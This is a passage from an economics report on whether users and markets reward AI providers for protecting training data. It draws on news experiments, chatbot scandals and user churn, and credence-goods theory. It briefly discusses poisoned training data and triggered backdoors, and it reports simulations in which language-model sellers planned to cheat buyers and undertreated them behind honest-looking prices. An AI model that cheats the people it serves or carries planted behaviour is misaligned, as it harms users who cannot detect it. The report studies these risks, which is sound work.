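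These results imply that a newspaper with an audience split evenly between Biden and Trump voters would lose between a fifth and a quarter of its sign-ups if it had a known slant in either direction. The earlier example with invented margins used a much smaller loss, 5 percent of a chatbot's users. But these participants had no habit to break, the researchers had told them what the paper left out, and the product was free. In a small separate test with 298 people, those who signed up for a *New York Times* newsletter were willing to pay 26 percent more for a year's subscription than those who did not, which supports using sign-ups as a rough guide to spending.

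An attacker who slants a model runs the least risk when most of its users already share the slant, because the provider would lose few customers even if the slant were fully explained to the public.

### The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* experiment

The best evidence that demand for a trusted source can rise when falsehood becomes more visible comes from Germany. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a study conducted with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper, which employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94 percent of them subscribers, took a short quiz on the newspaper's website. Half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were made by AI. The others saw only real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken.

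Readers got 28 percent of the answers right on the AI quiz, where guessing among the four options would have given 25 percent. The group that identified countries got 88 percent right. Failing the AI quiz made readers more worried about disinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly lowered their trust in every news source they were asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) put the fall at 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper.

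Their behaviour moved the other way. The newspaper could link about 6,000 of the participants to their reading records, and over the next three days those who had taken the AI quiz visited its pages 2.5 percent more often than the others. The gain shrank quickly and was too small to distinguish from chance after the first five days. It came from heavy readers, who were already opening more than 11 pages a day, while light readers' visits did not change.

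Five months later, about 2.9 percent of those who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4.1 percent of the comparison group. The gap had widened steadily since the second month. Campante and colleagues estimate that this gap was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. If that figure covers all of its 285,000 online subscribers, it is about 13 cents each per month, slightly more than the ten cents that integrity work costs in the invented examples.

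However, the retention result rests on a difference of about 37 cancellations, or 1.2 percentage points, between groups of about 3,000 subscribers each. The effect on subscriptions also grew while the effect on reading faded, which is odd. The worry did not last, as a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no difference in concern or trust between the two groups. Campante and colleagues have since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), which assigned about 150,000 subscribers to receive an article on spotting fake videos, a different article, or no email. The registry lists no results yet. With about 50,000 people in each group, the trial should show whether the effect on subscriptions is real.

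The economists explain the pattern with a simple model. Readers want accurate information, and AI fakes make every source less reliable. A careful newspaper can filter out some of the fakes, so it loses less reliability than other sources. It becomes more valuable relative to them, even though readers trust it a little less than before. If newspapers can choose how much to spend on filtering, the model predicts that the better ones will spend more and charge higher prices. An AI provider with sound training data would want the same advantage over its competitors.

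The newspaper is an imperfect comparison for AI providers because its readers already had reason to trust it. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had a long record, including its work on the Panama Papers, and the comparison group, which had not seen the AI pictures, rated its trust in the paper at 2.9 out of 3. The model works only if customers know which source filters better, and no chatbot user can currently tell which provider has the cleanest data. The quiz also warned readers about pictures made by other people, whereas a provider that warned its users about poisoned training data would be describing a possible fault in its own product. Trust in a chatbot might therefore fall further than the small drop the newspaper withstood.

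The quiz also did not change the amount readers said they would pay, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 1 percent. The newspaper benefited from fewer cancellations at the existing price, so an AI provider that copies it should expect customers to stay longer but not to pay more.

### Who pays for news, and for human authors

Most people pay nothing for online news. The Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 18 percent of people in 20 mostly rich countries had paid for online news in the previous year, about the same as in the three years before. Norway had the highest share, at 42 percent. The 2024 report found that about four in ten subscribers were paying less than the full price. Even where quality is the main selling point, then, a provider would have to serve most of its audience free or at a discount,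 and customers who bring in no profit give it no reason to invest in integrity.

People say they care who made the news. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) surveyed people in six countries for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* and found that 62 percent were comfortable with news made entirely by humans and 12 percent with news made entirely by AI. Toff and Simon (2023) showed Americans AI-written articles and labelled them as such for some readers. Those readers trusted the articles less, even though they did not judge them less accurate or less fair. Listing the sources behind each article largely removed this loss of trust.

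Without a label, readers seem unable to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a news item. Song, Suau and Santos Silva (2025), in *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, asked 801 people in Spain and 800 in Britain to rate invented news items about gender, climate change and COVID-19. How far people believed an item did not depend significantly on whether a person or ChatGPT had written it, but it did depend on the topic, the item's stance, and the reader's age, gender and politics.

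Readers who prefer human authors therefore care about an article's origin, which they can learn only if someone tells them. This preference is the closest thing in news to a demand for training data integrity. But none of these studies measured how much readers would pay for human authorship, and people can be uncomfortable with a product without being willing to pay to avoid it.

### Content credentials

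Content credentials are meant to show where a file came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other companies founded in 2021, writes the technical standard. A camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record to a file, saying which tool made it and what later changed. The record includes a fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so software can detect any change made without a new signed entry. However, anyone can delete the record, and many websites discard it when users upload a file, so a missing record doesn't show whether a file is authentic.

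Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed social media posts with and without provenance records to 595 people in the United States and Britain. The records often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when they showed that a picture combined several images. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest pictures. Ordinary editing software can produce an incomplete record, so an honest publisher that adopts provenance records risks making readers doubt its pictures.

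Labels also change how people see unlabeled content. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, put warnings on some false headlines and left others unmarked. People were willing to share 16 percent of the false headlines with warnings and 36 percent of the unmarked ones, compared with 30 percent when no headline carried a warning. They apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone had checked. Credentials could have the reverse effect because they certify content instead of warning about it. Readers who got used to them might start to distrust pictures without them, including the great majority of honest ones. That distrust would benefit publishers that can afford the technology at the expense of small ones.

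Readers do not buy credentials separately, so no market price shows what they are worth. The people who used a chatbot's source links to open only 1 percent of their web pages are unlikely to click on a small icon to read a file's editing history. A credential would be more useful to an AI developer, whose software could check millions of them. But developers normally extract plain text from web pages before training, which removes any record attached to a picture or page unless they choose to keep it. A signature also identifies only the signer, so the fake American think tank that an Israeli government contractor built could have signed every page of its website.

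### What AI companies buy when they license news

AI companies pay for news from known sources. In December 2023, OpenAI signed a deal with Axel Springer, the German publisher of *Bild*, *Die Welt* and *Politico*, to train on its articles and show summaries of them in ChatGPT, including paywalled articles. OpenAI's May 2024 agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

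AI companies that license news are partly buying legal safety. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and a licence removes that threat for the text it covers. The companies also get access to paywalled archives and to today's stories, which chatbots retrieve to answer questions about current events. Users can notice better retrieval, so companies have an ordinary commercial reason to pay for it.

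A licence can also improve integrity. Text that comes straight from a publisher has a known origin, and outsiders have fewer chances to alter it than to alter a page collected by a web crawler. But licensed text is only an addition to the training data. Ten million articles of 1,000 tokens each would make up less than 0.1 percent of a collection of 15 trillion tokens. Experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned documents elsewhere in the collection would work just as well whether or not the licensed articles were included.

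Known origin does not guarantee reliability either. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* readers rated their own newspaper 2.9 out of 3 for trust and *Bild* about 0.8, though both papers would pass a test of authenticity. These readers may be biased against a rival paper, but few people would consider the two interchangeable.

The size of the payments is therefore poor evidence that AI companies value integrity. It is even weaker evidence that their users do, because users pay one subscription price whatever the mix of sources. A developer buying licences for the sake of integrity would also have to check or discard the open web text it already has, and a licence does not require either.

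## Whether users leave after a failure is exposed

The news experiments tested whether people would sign up for a newsletter. Public scandals at AI companies are a more direct test of whether customers leave, because they affect people who already use the product. Several chatbots have had scandals since the start of 2025, and analytics firms estimated their downloads, visits and payments before and after. Usage changes a lot from month to month even without a scandal, so these estimates need to be compared with the product's earlier trend and with its rivals.

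None of these episodes cleanly tests how users punish providers for poisoned training data. Nobody showed that an outsider had corrupted the data in any of them, and one involved no fault in the chatbot.

| Episode | What became public | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Unprompted talk of "white genocide" in South Africa | A change to the chatbot's instructions |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler | A faulty update and an instruction that the company later removed |
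| DeepSeek, from January 2025 | Censored answers about Chinese politics | Filters in the app and deliberate choices in training |
| ChatGPT, from early 2026 | Advertisements | Sponsorship |
| ChatGPT, February 2026 | A contract with the Pentagon | A business decision |

### Grok's offensive answers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed the May 2025 episode on an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The answers stopped within hours. Figures from the marketing site Exploding Topics show that visits to Grok's website rose 7 percent in May and fell 12 percent in June. The June fall could be a delayed reaction, but visits had also dropped by about a sixth in April, before the scandal.

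On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments on X, Musk's social network. PolitiFact reports that some of them followed a provocation by a troll account. xAI attributed the posts to an update with outdated code that made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts" (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said that models like Grok are trained on unfiltered online data, and that xAI's changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic material (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)).

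Grok's daily iPhone downloads then rose from 52,000 to 197,000 by mid-July, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) estimates that the app's monthly revenue grew 161 percent between June and August. Over the same period, revenue grew 55 percent for Gemini and 40 percent for Claude, and fell 8 percent for ChatGPT.

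The most likely reason is that xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on July 9, the day after the posts, and added animated companions on July 14. Moore and Zhao (2025), in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, credit these launches with a rise of nearly 40 percent in mobile use that month. The launches could have hidden a smaller loss of users from the scandal. For example, a 45 percent gain and a 5 percent loss would still produce a 40 percent rise. Some users may also have enjoyed Grok's offensive output, just as most Biden voters in the newsletter experiment put up with a left-wing slant.

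Grok later lost many users, but the antisemitic posts are an unlikely cause because the decline began more than half a year after them. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series of estimates, shows that Grok's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States rose from 12 percent in August 2025 to over 15 percent in February 2026. By June, the share had fallen to 8.7 percent, and Apptopia found that casual users were leaving.

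### DeepSeek's censorship

DeepSeek's censorship was public knowledge before most people had tried the app. In January 2025, when the app topped the app store charts, Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot would start writing about the Tiananmen Square massacre, then delete the text and suggest another subject. A filter in the app did this, so people who ran the model on their own computers could avoid it, but their copies still had the censorship that the model had learned in training.

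*R1dacted* (2025) measured the learned part of the censorship in R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model. The researchers took 10,030 questions that R1 was prone to censor and put them to V3, the company's general-purpose model, which had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored about 13 percent of them, far less than R1 did, so much of R1's censorship probably came from the later stages of its training. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), DeepSeek carried out that training under constraints set by the Chinese state, and outsiders have since reduced the censorship by training the model further on factual answers. DeepSeek could censor its model this way with data that was authentic, documented and exactly as intended, so the case is about how users react to a known slant rather than to a failure of data integrity.

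Few early DeepSeek users seemed to mind its flaws. Appfigures' *This Is What Users Really Think About DeepSeek, China's ChatGPT Rival* (2025) found that 83 percent of the app's reviews were positive, compared with 89 percent of ChatGPT's, although some users complained about censorship and privacy. In September, the US standards agency NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

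By August 2025 the app's mobile use was 22 percent below its peak and its web traffic was more than 40 percent below, according to Moore and Zhao. In China, its average monthly downloads fell 72 percent in the second quarter, and ByteDance's Doubao overtook the app (Tech Edition, 2025). Users who moved to Doubao did not escape censorship, because China requires every licensed chatbot to follow the same rules.

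In the United States, where people had more choice, Apptopia estimates that DeepSeek's daily users fell from 179,000 in September 2025 to 114,000 in March 2026, about 1 percent of the market. Censorship may have contributed, but so may security warnings. The US, German and Australian governments had all tried to limit the app's use, according to ClickOrlando (2026). DeepSeek remained popular where American services were restricted or where Chinese phone makers installed it as the default chatbot. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes DeepSeek's spread mainly to its being free and openly licensed, although Microsoft is a competitor.

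### Advertising in ChatGPT

When OpenAI added ads to ChatGPT, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials attacking the decision and promised that Claude would never carry ads. Free Press Journal, citing card payments by about 28 million American consumers, reports that Claude then gained paying subscribers in record numbers. By June 2026 it had about 75 percent more paying customers than in January, according to The Next Web (2026). Free Press Journal also credits new products and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so the effect of the promise alone is unknown.

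ChatGPT's losses are harder to find. Its monthly users worldwide rose 1.8 percent in February, while those of Gemini, Grok and Perplexity fell, according to Similarweb figures published by Aigazine. Apptopia estimates that ChatGPT's share of American daily users fell by about 3 percentage points that month, but it had already been losing more than 2 points a month since August 2025, mostly to Gemini. Apptopia attributes this to Google's ability to promote Gemini through Android and search. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's web traffic fell 5.6 percent in December, before the advertisements, while Gemini's grew 28 percent.

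In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) asked 1,999 American users in June 2026 to choose between hypothetical subscription plans. They valued avoiding sponsored answers at $6.46 a month, more than twice the $2.97 they would pay to keep their conversations out of training data. The estimates exclude choices in which people rejected both plans, so they probably overstate what a typical user would pay. ChatGPT was still the main assistant of 58 percent of respondents, although its free users could have moved to a free rival that had promised not to carry advertisements. If they valued that promise at $6.46 a month, most of them must have valued staying with ChatGPT even more.

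### The boycott over the Pentagon contract

Some users left ChatGPT on principle in early 2026. On February 27, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to loosen safeguards on military use of Claude (Axios, *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, 2026). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the next day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the value of OpenAI's deal at up to $200 million. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT.

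Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. On February 28, almost four times as many Americans deleted the ChatGPT app as the day before, and Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. Over the first four days, deletions averaged three times their normal level. Yet ChatGPT's daily app users in the United States were only 2 percent below the previous week. Visits to its website that Sunday were 17 percent lower than a week earlier, so the app figures may understate the reaction.

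Estimating how many users left requires knowing how many people normally delete the app. Four days of deletions at three times the normal level add eight ordinary days' worth. Apptopia put ChatGPT's churn, the share of users who stop using an app, at 25 percent in February. If that is a monthly rate and everyone who stopped also deleted the app, the extra deletions would amount to about 7 percent of users. The true figure should be well below that, because many people stop using an app without deleting it.

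| Share of US daily chatbot app users, 2026 | January | February | March | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 45.3% | 42% | 38.7% | 38.1% |
| Gemini | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% | About 25% |
| Claude | 1.5% | About 4% | 10% | 13.1% |

These estimates, from Apptopia and its earlier briefs, cover the largest chatbot apps. ChatGPT's share fell by about as much in March as it had in February, before the boycott. Allowing for overall market growth, its daily users fell by roughly 3 percent in March, compared with a little over 1 percent a month since September. The extra loss of about 2 percent is a reasonable estimate of the boycott's effect, but rounding in the published shares alone could mean the true figure is less than 1 percent or more than 3.

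FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that QuitGPT claimed a larger following of 2.5 million people, including those who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all of them had left, they would have been about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users worldwide.

Claude's gains were much larger relative to its size, and they lasted for months. Apptopia estimates that its share of American daily users reached 16.6 percent in July before falling to 14.4 percent in August, but attributes the success largely to product improvements and advertising for the app. Claude's daily downloads had been growing since late January, a month before the Pentagon dispute became front-page news.

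The typical new Claude user seems to have added the app without giving up ChatGPT. The share of Claude's app users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58 percent in January to 66 percent in May. This doesn't establish Apptopia's conclusion that Claude was not taking consumers from ChatGPT on phones, because people who had abandoned ChatGPT would not appear among users of both.

Payment data give an approximate upper limit on how many subscribers left over an exposed failure. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed more than 40,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4 percent were still paying for ChatGPT. The fifth who had stopped include everyone who left over the advertisements, the Pentagon contract, the price or lack of use. The panel may miss some cancellations, so the real loss could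 be somewhat larger.

### What makes leaving hard or easy

Estimates differ on how many users have a second chatbot ready. Apptopia estimates that 86 percent of Americans who regularly use chatbot apps use only one, counting only apps a person opens at least five times a month. In Zou's survey, 43 percent chose different main assistants for different kinds of task. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 mostly tech-savvy people, found that they typically used two or three assistants. Both surveys include use on computers, which Apptopia's figure leaves out.

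People who download a second chatbot app don't necessarily use the first one less. Apptopia studied four combinations of original and newly downloaded apps. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 percent less time in ChatGPT over the next month, but in the other three combinations, people spent more time in their original app than before.

A chatbot also becomes more useful as it accumulates a person's past conversations, preferences and files, which the person gives up by leaving. Shortly before the boycott, Anthropic reduced this loss by releasing a feature that lets people import their stored history into Claude. Bundling is harder to overcome, because an employee can't cancel a company's contract. Zou found that only 28 percent of paid Copilot plans were personal purchases, with employers or schools supplying the rest.

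People may also hesitate to switch because they distrust the alternative. In Zou's survey, 76 percent of Claude's users ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 percent of those who had heard of it but never used it. Using a product may build trust, or people who already trust a company may be more likely to try its product.

Lack of information is another obstacle. More than 80 percent of Zou's respondents worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60 percent didn't know whether their own assistant was training on them. Knowing the answer predicted protective steps, such as deleting history, better than a one-point increase in concern on a five-point scale did. The same lack of knowledge would make users less likely to react to a scandal about poisoned data.

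Users can leave more easily when they have a free alternative or already subscribe to a competitor. Among people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December, 72.5 percent still paid for ChatGPT six months later, about 8 percentage points fewer than among ChatGPT subscribers without Claude. A quarter kept only Claude, and 5 percent kept only ChatGPT. YipitData does not claim that Claude caused the 8-point difference, because people who subscribe to two chatbots may be unusually willing to switch.

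Users leave quickly when a product itself disappoints, so switching costs cannot explain all the loyalty. According to Apptopia, Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84 percent of its American daily users between March and July 2026, before the company merged it into its business version.

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, argues that boycotts work when they have a clear target and people have good alternatives (The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*). Users had both in the Pentagon dispute, because one company had refused terms that its rival's critics objected to. They would rarely have such a choice after a provider's training data was poisoned. They would know that one provider had failed but not whether the others' data was cleaner, and many chatbots share sources and repeat the same false claims.

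### How many users would leave

Probably 1 to 2 percent of a large chatbot's users would leave for good after a widely reported integrity failure, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to 5 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the boycott, where the extra loss was about 2 percent, and on Grok, which had no visible loss. The boycott may overstate the effect because it had an organised campaign, users had an obvious alternative, and some who left may have returned.

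It could also understate the effect, because a military contract does not make a chatbot's answers worse. People might react more strongly to a planted flaw that emptied their bank account or corrupted their company's software. Providers can fix some faults before many people leave, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. Poisoned training data could take much longer to fix, giving users more time to leave. A loss of 10 percent or more is possible in such a case, but none of these episodes is similar enough to test that.

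The earlier estimates of the profit needed to justify integrity work assumed that 5 percent of users would leave. If only 1 percent leave, the required profit is five times as large in every case. With the same invented costs, a provider would need a profit of $0.50 to $2 per user per month to justify preventing a slant that testers watch for, and $10 for one that nobody tests for. For triggered behaviour, it would need between $10 and $1,000.

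## Other markets where buyers cannot judge quality

If only one or two users in a hundred leave a chatbot after a scandal, the risk of losing customers gives its provider little reason to be careful with training data. Long before AI companies, surgeons, garages and food producers had to sell quality that customers can't see. Some of these markets work and others fail, and economists have identified some of the reasons.

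### How an expert seller can cheat

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) presents the standard theory, combining scattered earlier results into one model. A customer has a problem that is either minor or serious and doesn't know which. The seller diagnoses it and can then cheat in three ways. Undertreatment means doing a cheap repair that leaves a serious problem unsolved. Overtreatment means doing an expensive repair when a cheap one would have worked. Overcharging means billing for an expensive repair after doing a cheap one. A car owner discovers undertreatment because the car still doesn't run, but an owner who was overtreated or overcharged gets a working car and leaves satisfied.

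The worry is realistic. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a survey in which more than half of American car repairs were judged unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

Two safeguards can keep the seller honest. Liability requires the seller to solve the customer's problem. Verifiability lets the customer check which repair the seller did, but not whether it was necessary. Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that either one is enough for customers to get the right repair, if all customers are alike and stay with the seller who examined them. This holds for any number of sellers, and competition only determines whether sellers or customers keep the gains from trade.

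A numerical example shows how the safeguards work. Suppose a working car is worth 10 to its owner, a cheap repair costs the garage 2, and an expensive one costs 6. Half of customers need the cheap repair and half need the expensive one. Prices are whole numbers, and a customer or garage that doesn't trade gets 1.6.

With no safeguard, the garage does the cheap repair every time and charges for the expensive one. That fixes half the cars, so a visit is worth 5 on average, and customers who expect this will pay at most 3. The garage would then earn 1, less than the 1.6 it gets by not trading. The market collapses, even though honest repairs would create an average gain of 6 for the two sides to share.

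With liability, every car leaves the garage working. Customers will pay up to 8, and the garage earns 4 after average costs of 4.

Verifiability works through profit margins. Suppose a cheap repair costs a garage 2 and an expensive one costs it 6. If it charges 6 and 10, it earns 4 either way and has no reason to do the wrong repair. If it charges 6 and 8, it earns 4 on the cheap repair and only 2 on the expensive one, so customers should expect the cheap repair whatever is wrong with the car. Verifiability therefore protects only customers who can work out the seller's costs.

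The other two conditions matter as well. When customers differ, a garage without competitors may examine some customers' cars properly and sell other customers an expensive repair without checking whether they need it. When customers can easily get a second opinion and liability is the only safeguard, some garages specialise in minor repairs, and customers whose cars have serious problems pay for two examinations.

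### Where training data fits

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out that economists use the term "credence goods" for two different situations. In the first, a motorist doesn't know which repair the car needs but notices whether it runs afterwards. In the second, someone buying organic vegetables knows what they want but can't observe whether they got it, even after eating them. Training data integrity is like the second situation, because buyers can't observe it even after using the model.

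The model is therefore too optimistic about AI in one respect. A provider that skips its integrity work undertreats its users, but unlike the motorist, they don't find out. Overtreatment is hardly a concern. Overcharging would mean advertising careful data work without doing it.

AI companies could also overcharge customers by misreporting token counts, as Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*. Providers bill for each token a model produces, but customers receive only text, and the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. A provider whose model wrote "Damascus" as two tokens could therefore bill for four. The researchers wrote a program that finds longer but still plausible splits, and it brought in more revenue than it cost to run. They didn't show that any company does this. They propose charging by the character, which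 customers can count, but nobody has a comparable unit for the care that went into a training set.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a more encouraging result by Winand Emons (2001), in which customers can see that a seller has already paid for enough capacity to treat everyone properly. If using that capacity costs nothing extra, the seller gains nothing by cheating, and customers can trust it without checking its work. An AI provider could try something similar by building secure data systems that outsiders can see. This would suit access controls and tamper-proof logs, which cost little to keep using, better than strict filtering, which would remove some useful text from every new model's training data.

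### Testing the safeguards in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 students, using the numbers from the garage example. The students played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. In each round, sellers posted prices for the cheap and expensive treatments, and buyers decided whether to trade. Afterwards buyers learned what they had earned, so they knew if their problem remained unsolved.

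The economists varied four features independently, which made 16 versions of the market. Under liability, the software prevented sellers from undertreating. Under verifiability, it charged buyers for the treatment they had received. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before. With competition, they could choose among all four sellers instead of meeting one at random.

The table gives efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the participants achieved. Zero means they earned no more than if nobody had traded.

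| Safeguard | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability provided nearly all of the protection for buyers. Verifiability alone was no better than having no safeguard, although in theory it should have worked as well as liability. Sellers rarely posted prices with equal margins. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which look like a fair split but make the cheap treatment more profitable. With verifiability alone, sellers undertreated 60 percent of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment.

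Without safeguards, reputation and competition drew more buyers into the market but didn't improve the service. Buyers traded in 45 percent of rounds with neither, 63 percent with reputation, 73 percent with competition and 85 percent with both. In all four versions of the experiment, sellers undertreated more than half of the buyers with serious problems. Buyers earned between 0.75 and 1.21 a round on average, when they could have earned 1.6 by staying out of the market. A busy market is therefore poor evidence that customers get what they pay for, and the same caution applies to the rapid growth of chatbots.

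Reputation may have failed because cheating often went unnoticed. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their result with experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran, in which buyers always found out about poor quality and reputation had a large effect. In Dulleck and colleagues' 2011 experiment, a seller who gave everyone the cheap treatment still satisfied half of them, so the chance of discovery was 50 percent per sale, far higher than any plausible monthly chance of discovering a backdoor.

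The comparison isn't entirely fair to AI companies. Buyers in the experiment knew only their own history with a seller and couldn't warn one another, whereas the press reports on chatbots that are exposed. The sellers also knew when the game would end. Even so, about a quarter of the sellers who faced no safeguard gave every buyer the right treatment for all 16 rounds.

With neither reputation nor competition, liability also raised the average price paid, from 7.08 without any safeguard to 7.77. Buyers still earned more, 2.12 a round instead of 1.00. But the software enforced the rule perfectly and for free. Dulleck and colleagues note that real courts often can't measure whether a treatment worked, which is also a problem for AI liability.

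### Language models as buyers and sellers

If people let AI agents shop for them, the buyers in these markets may not be human. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a one-round version of the game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet playing all four sellers and all four buyers. Erlei simulated 40 markets for each combination of safeguard and seller instructions.

No buyer in any market approached a seller when there was no safeguard or only verifiability, but every buyer did when there was liability. The buyers had good reason to be cautious, because sellers with no stated goal, or told to maximise their own earnings, usually planned to cheat. Sellers told to maximise buyers' and sellers' combined earnings planned to be honest, but buyers couldn't see those instructions.

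People were more trusting and mostly more honest. When Americans played both roles without safeguards, 66 percent of buyers approached a seller, and about 30 percent of sellers planned to cheat at least one buyer. When the sellers were copies of Claude, only 44 to 50 percent of human buyers approached one. With liability, 77 or 78 percent of buyers traded, whether the seller was a person or a model.

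In one variation, Erlei gave the selling models 300 records from the human markets. The records showed the prices on offer and which seller each buyer chose, but not how sellers treated their customers. Under verifiability, these models posted prices with equal margins, which signal that a seller has no reason to cheat. Buyers approached them as often as they approached human sellers, but the models still undertreated their customers.

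Disclosure worked better. Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to Claude and choose its goal. When buyers could see that goal, sellers who chose to maximise combined earnings took business from the selfish ones, and the market became highly efficient without any other safeguard. The improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden. Buyers in the experiment had little reason to doubt the goals they saw, but a real provider's customers have to trust that training gave the model its advertised goals, and planted data is one way training can fail to do so.

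In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Most one-round markets again collapsed without liability, with two exceptions. Sellers told to maximise combined earnings attracted nearly every buyer, but at prices so low that they lost money. Under verifiability, sellers with no stated goal also attracted every buyer and then planned to cheat them.

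When the same eight models played for 16 rounds, prices fell quickly and most buyers were soon trading, but the cheating continued. Buyers looked at how low a price was and ignored what the margins implied about the seller's motives. Reputation had opposite effects depending on the sellers' instructions. When sellers pursued their own earnings, the four buyers together made $55 over the game if they could recognise sellers and $160 if they couldn't, compared with about $102 if they had never traded. When sellers had no stated goal, recognising them raised the buyers' total from $103 to $184.

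These markets are highly simplified. They have two treatments, known odds and known costs, and the models were prompted to pretend to be participants. Newer models might understand the incentives better. Buyers also learned their earnings after every round, so the experiments didn't cover faults that go undiscovered. But if shopping agents did behave like GPT-5.1, they would reward the cheapest provider and make it harder for providers to recover the cost of integrity work.

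### Restaurant hygiene grades

Outside the laboratory, inspectors, labels, tests and disasters have revealed hidden quality to buyers, with mixed commercial results.

| Market | What buyers couldn't see | What revealed it | Did demand reward quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants in Los Angeles | How clean the kitchen was | A grade in the window | Yes, modestly |
| Organic food | How farmers grew it | A legally defined label | Yes, among a minority of shoppers |
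| Infant milk in China | An industrial chemical | Sick children, then laboratory tests | Yes, but mainly foreign brands |
| Dietary supplements in the United States | What the pills contained | Occasional laboratory tests | Little sign of it |
| Credit ratings | How well the agency judged risk | Mass defaults | No |

Los Angeles County already inspected restaurant kitchens when, in 1998, it introduced letter grades for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. Revenue rose 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell 1 percent at those with a C. The results were similar in cities that required restaurants to post the card and cities that left it voluntary. Good restaurants wanted to show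 their grades, and diners could infer that a missing card meant a poor one.

Jin and Leslie also reported that fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illnesses. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, described the original estimate as a 20 percent reduction and found that better data and methods did not support it. One problem was that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California, which distorted the comparison with the rest of the state. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same title, defended their conclusion but acknowledged that the decline was not significant when they compared Los Angeles only with the rest of Southern California.

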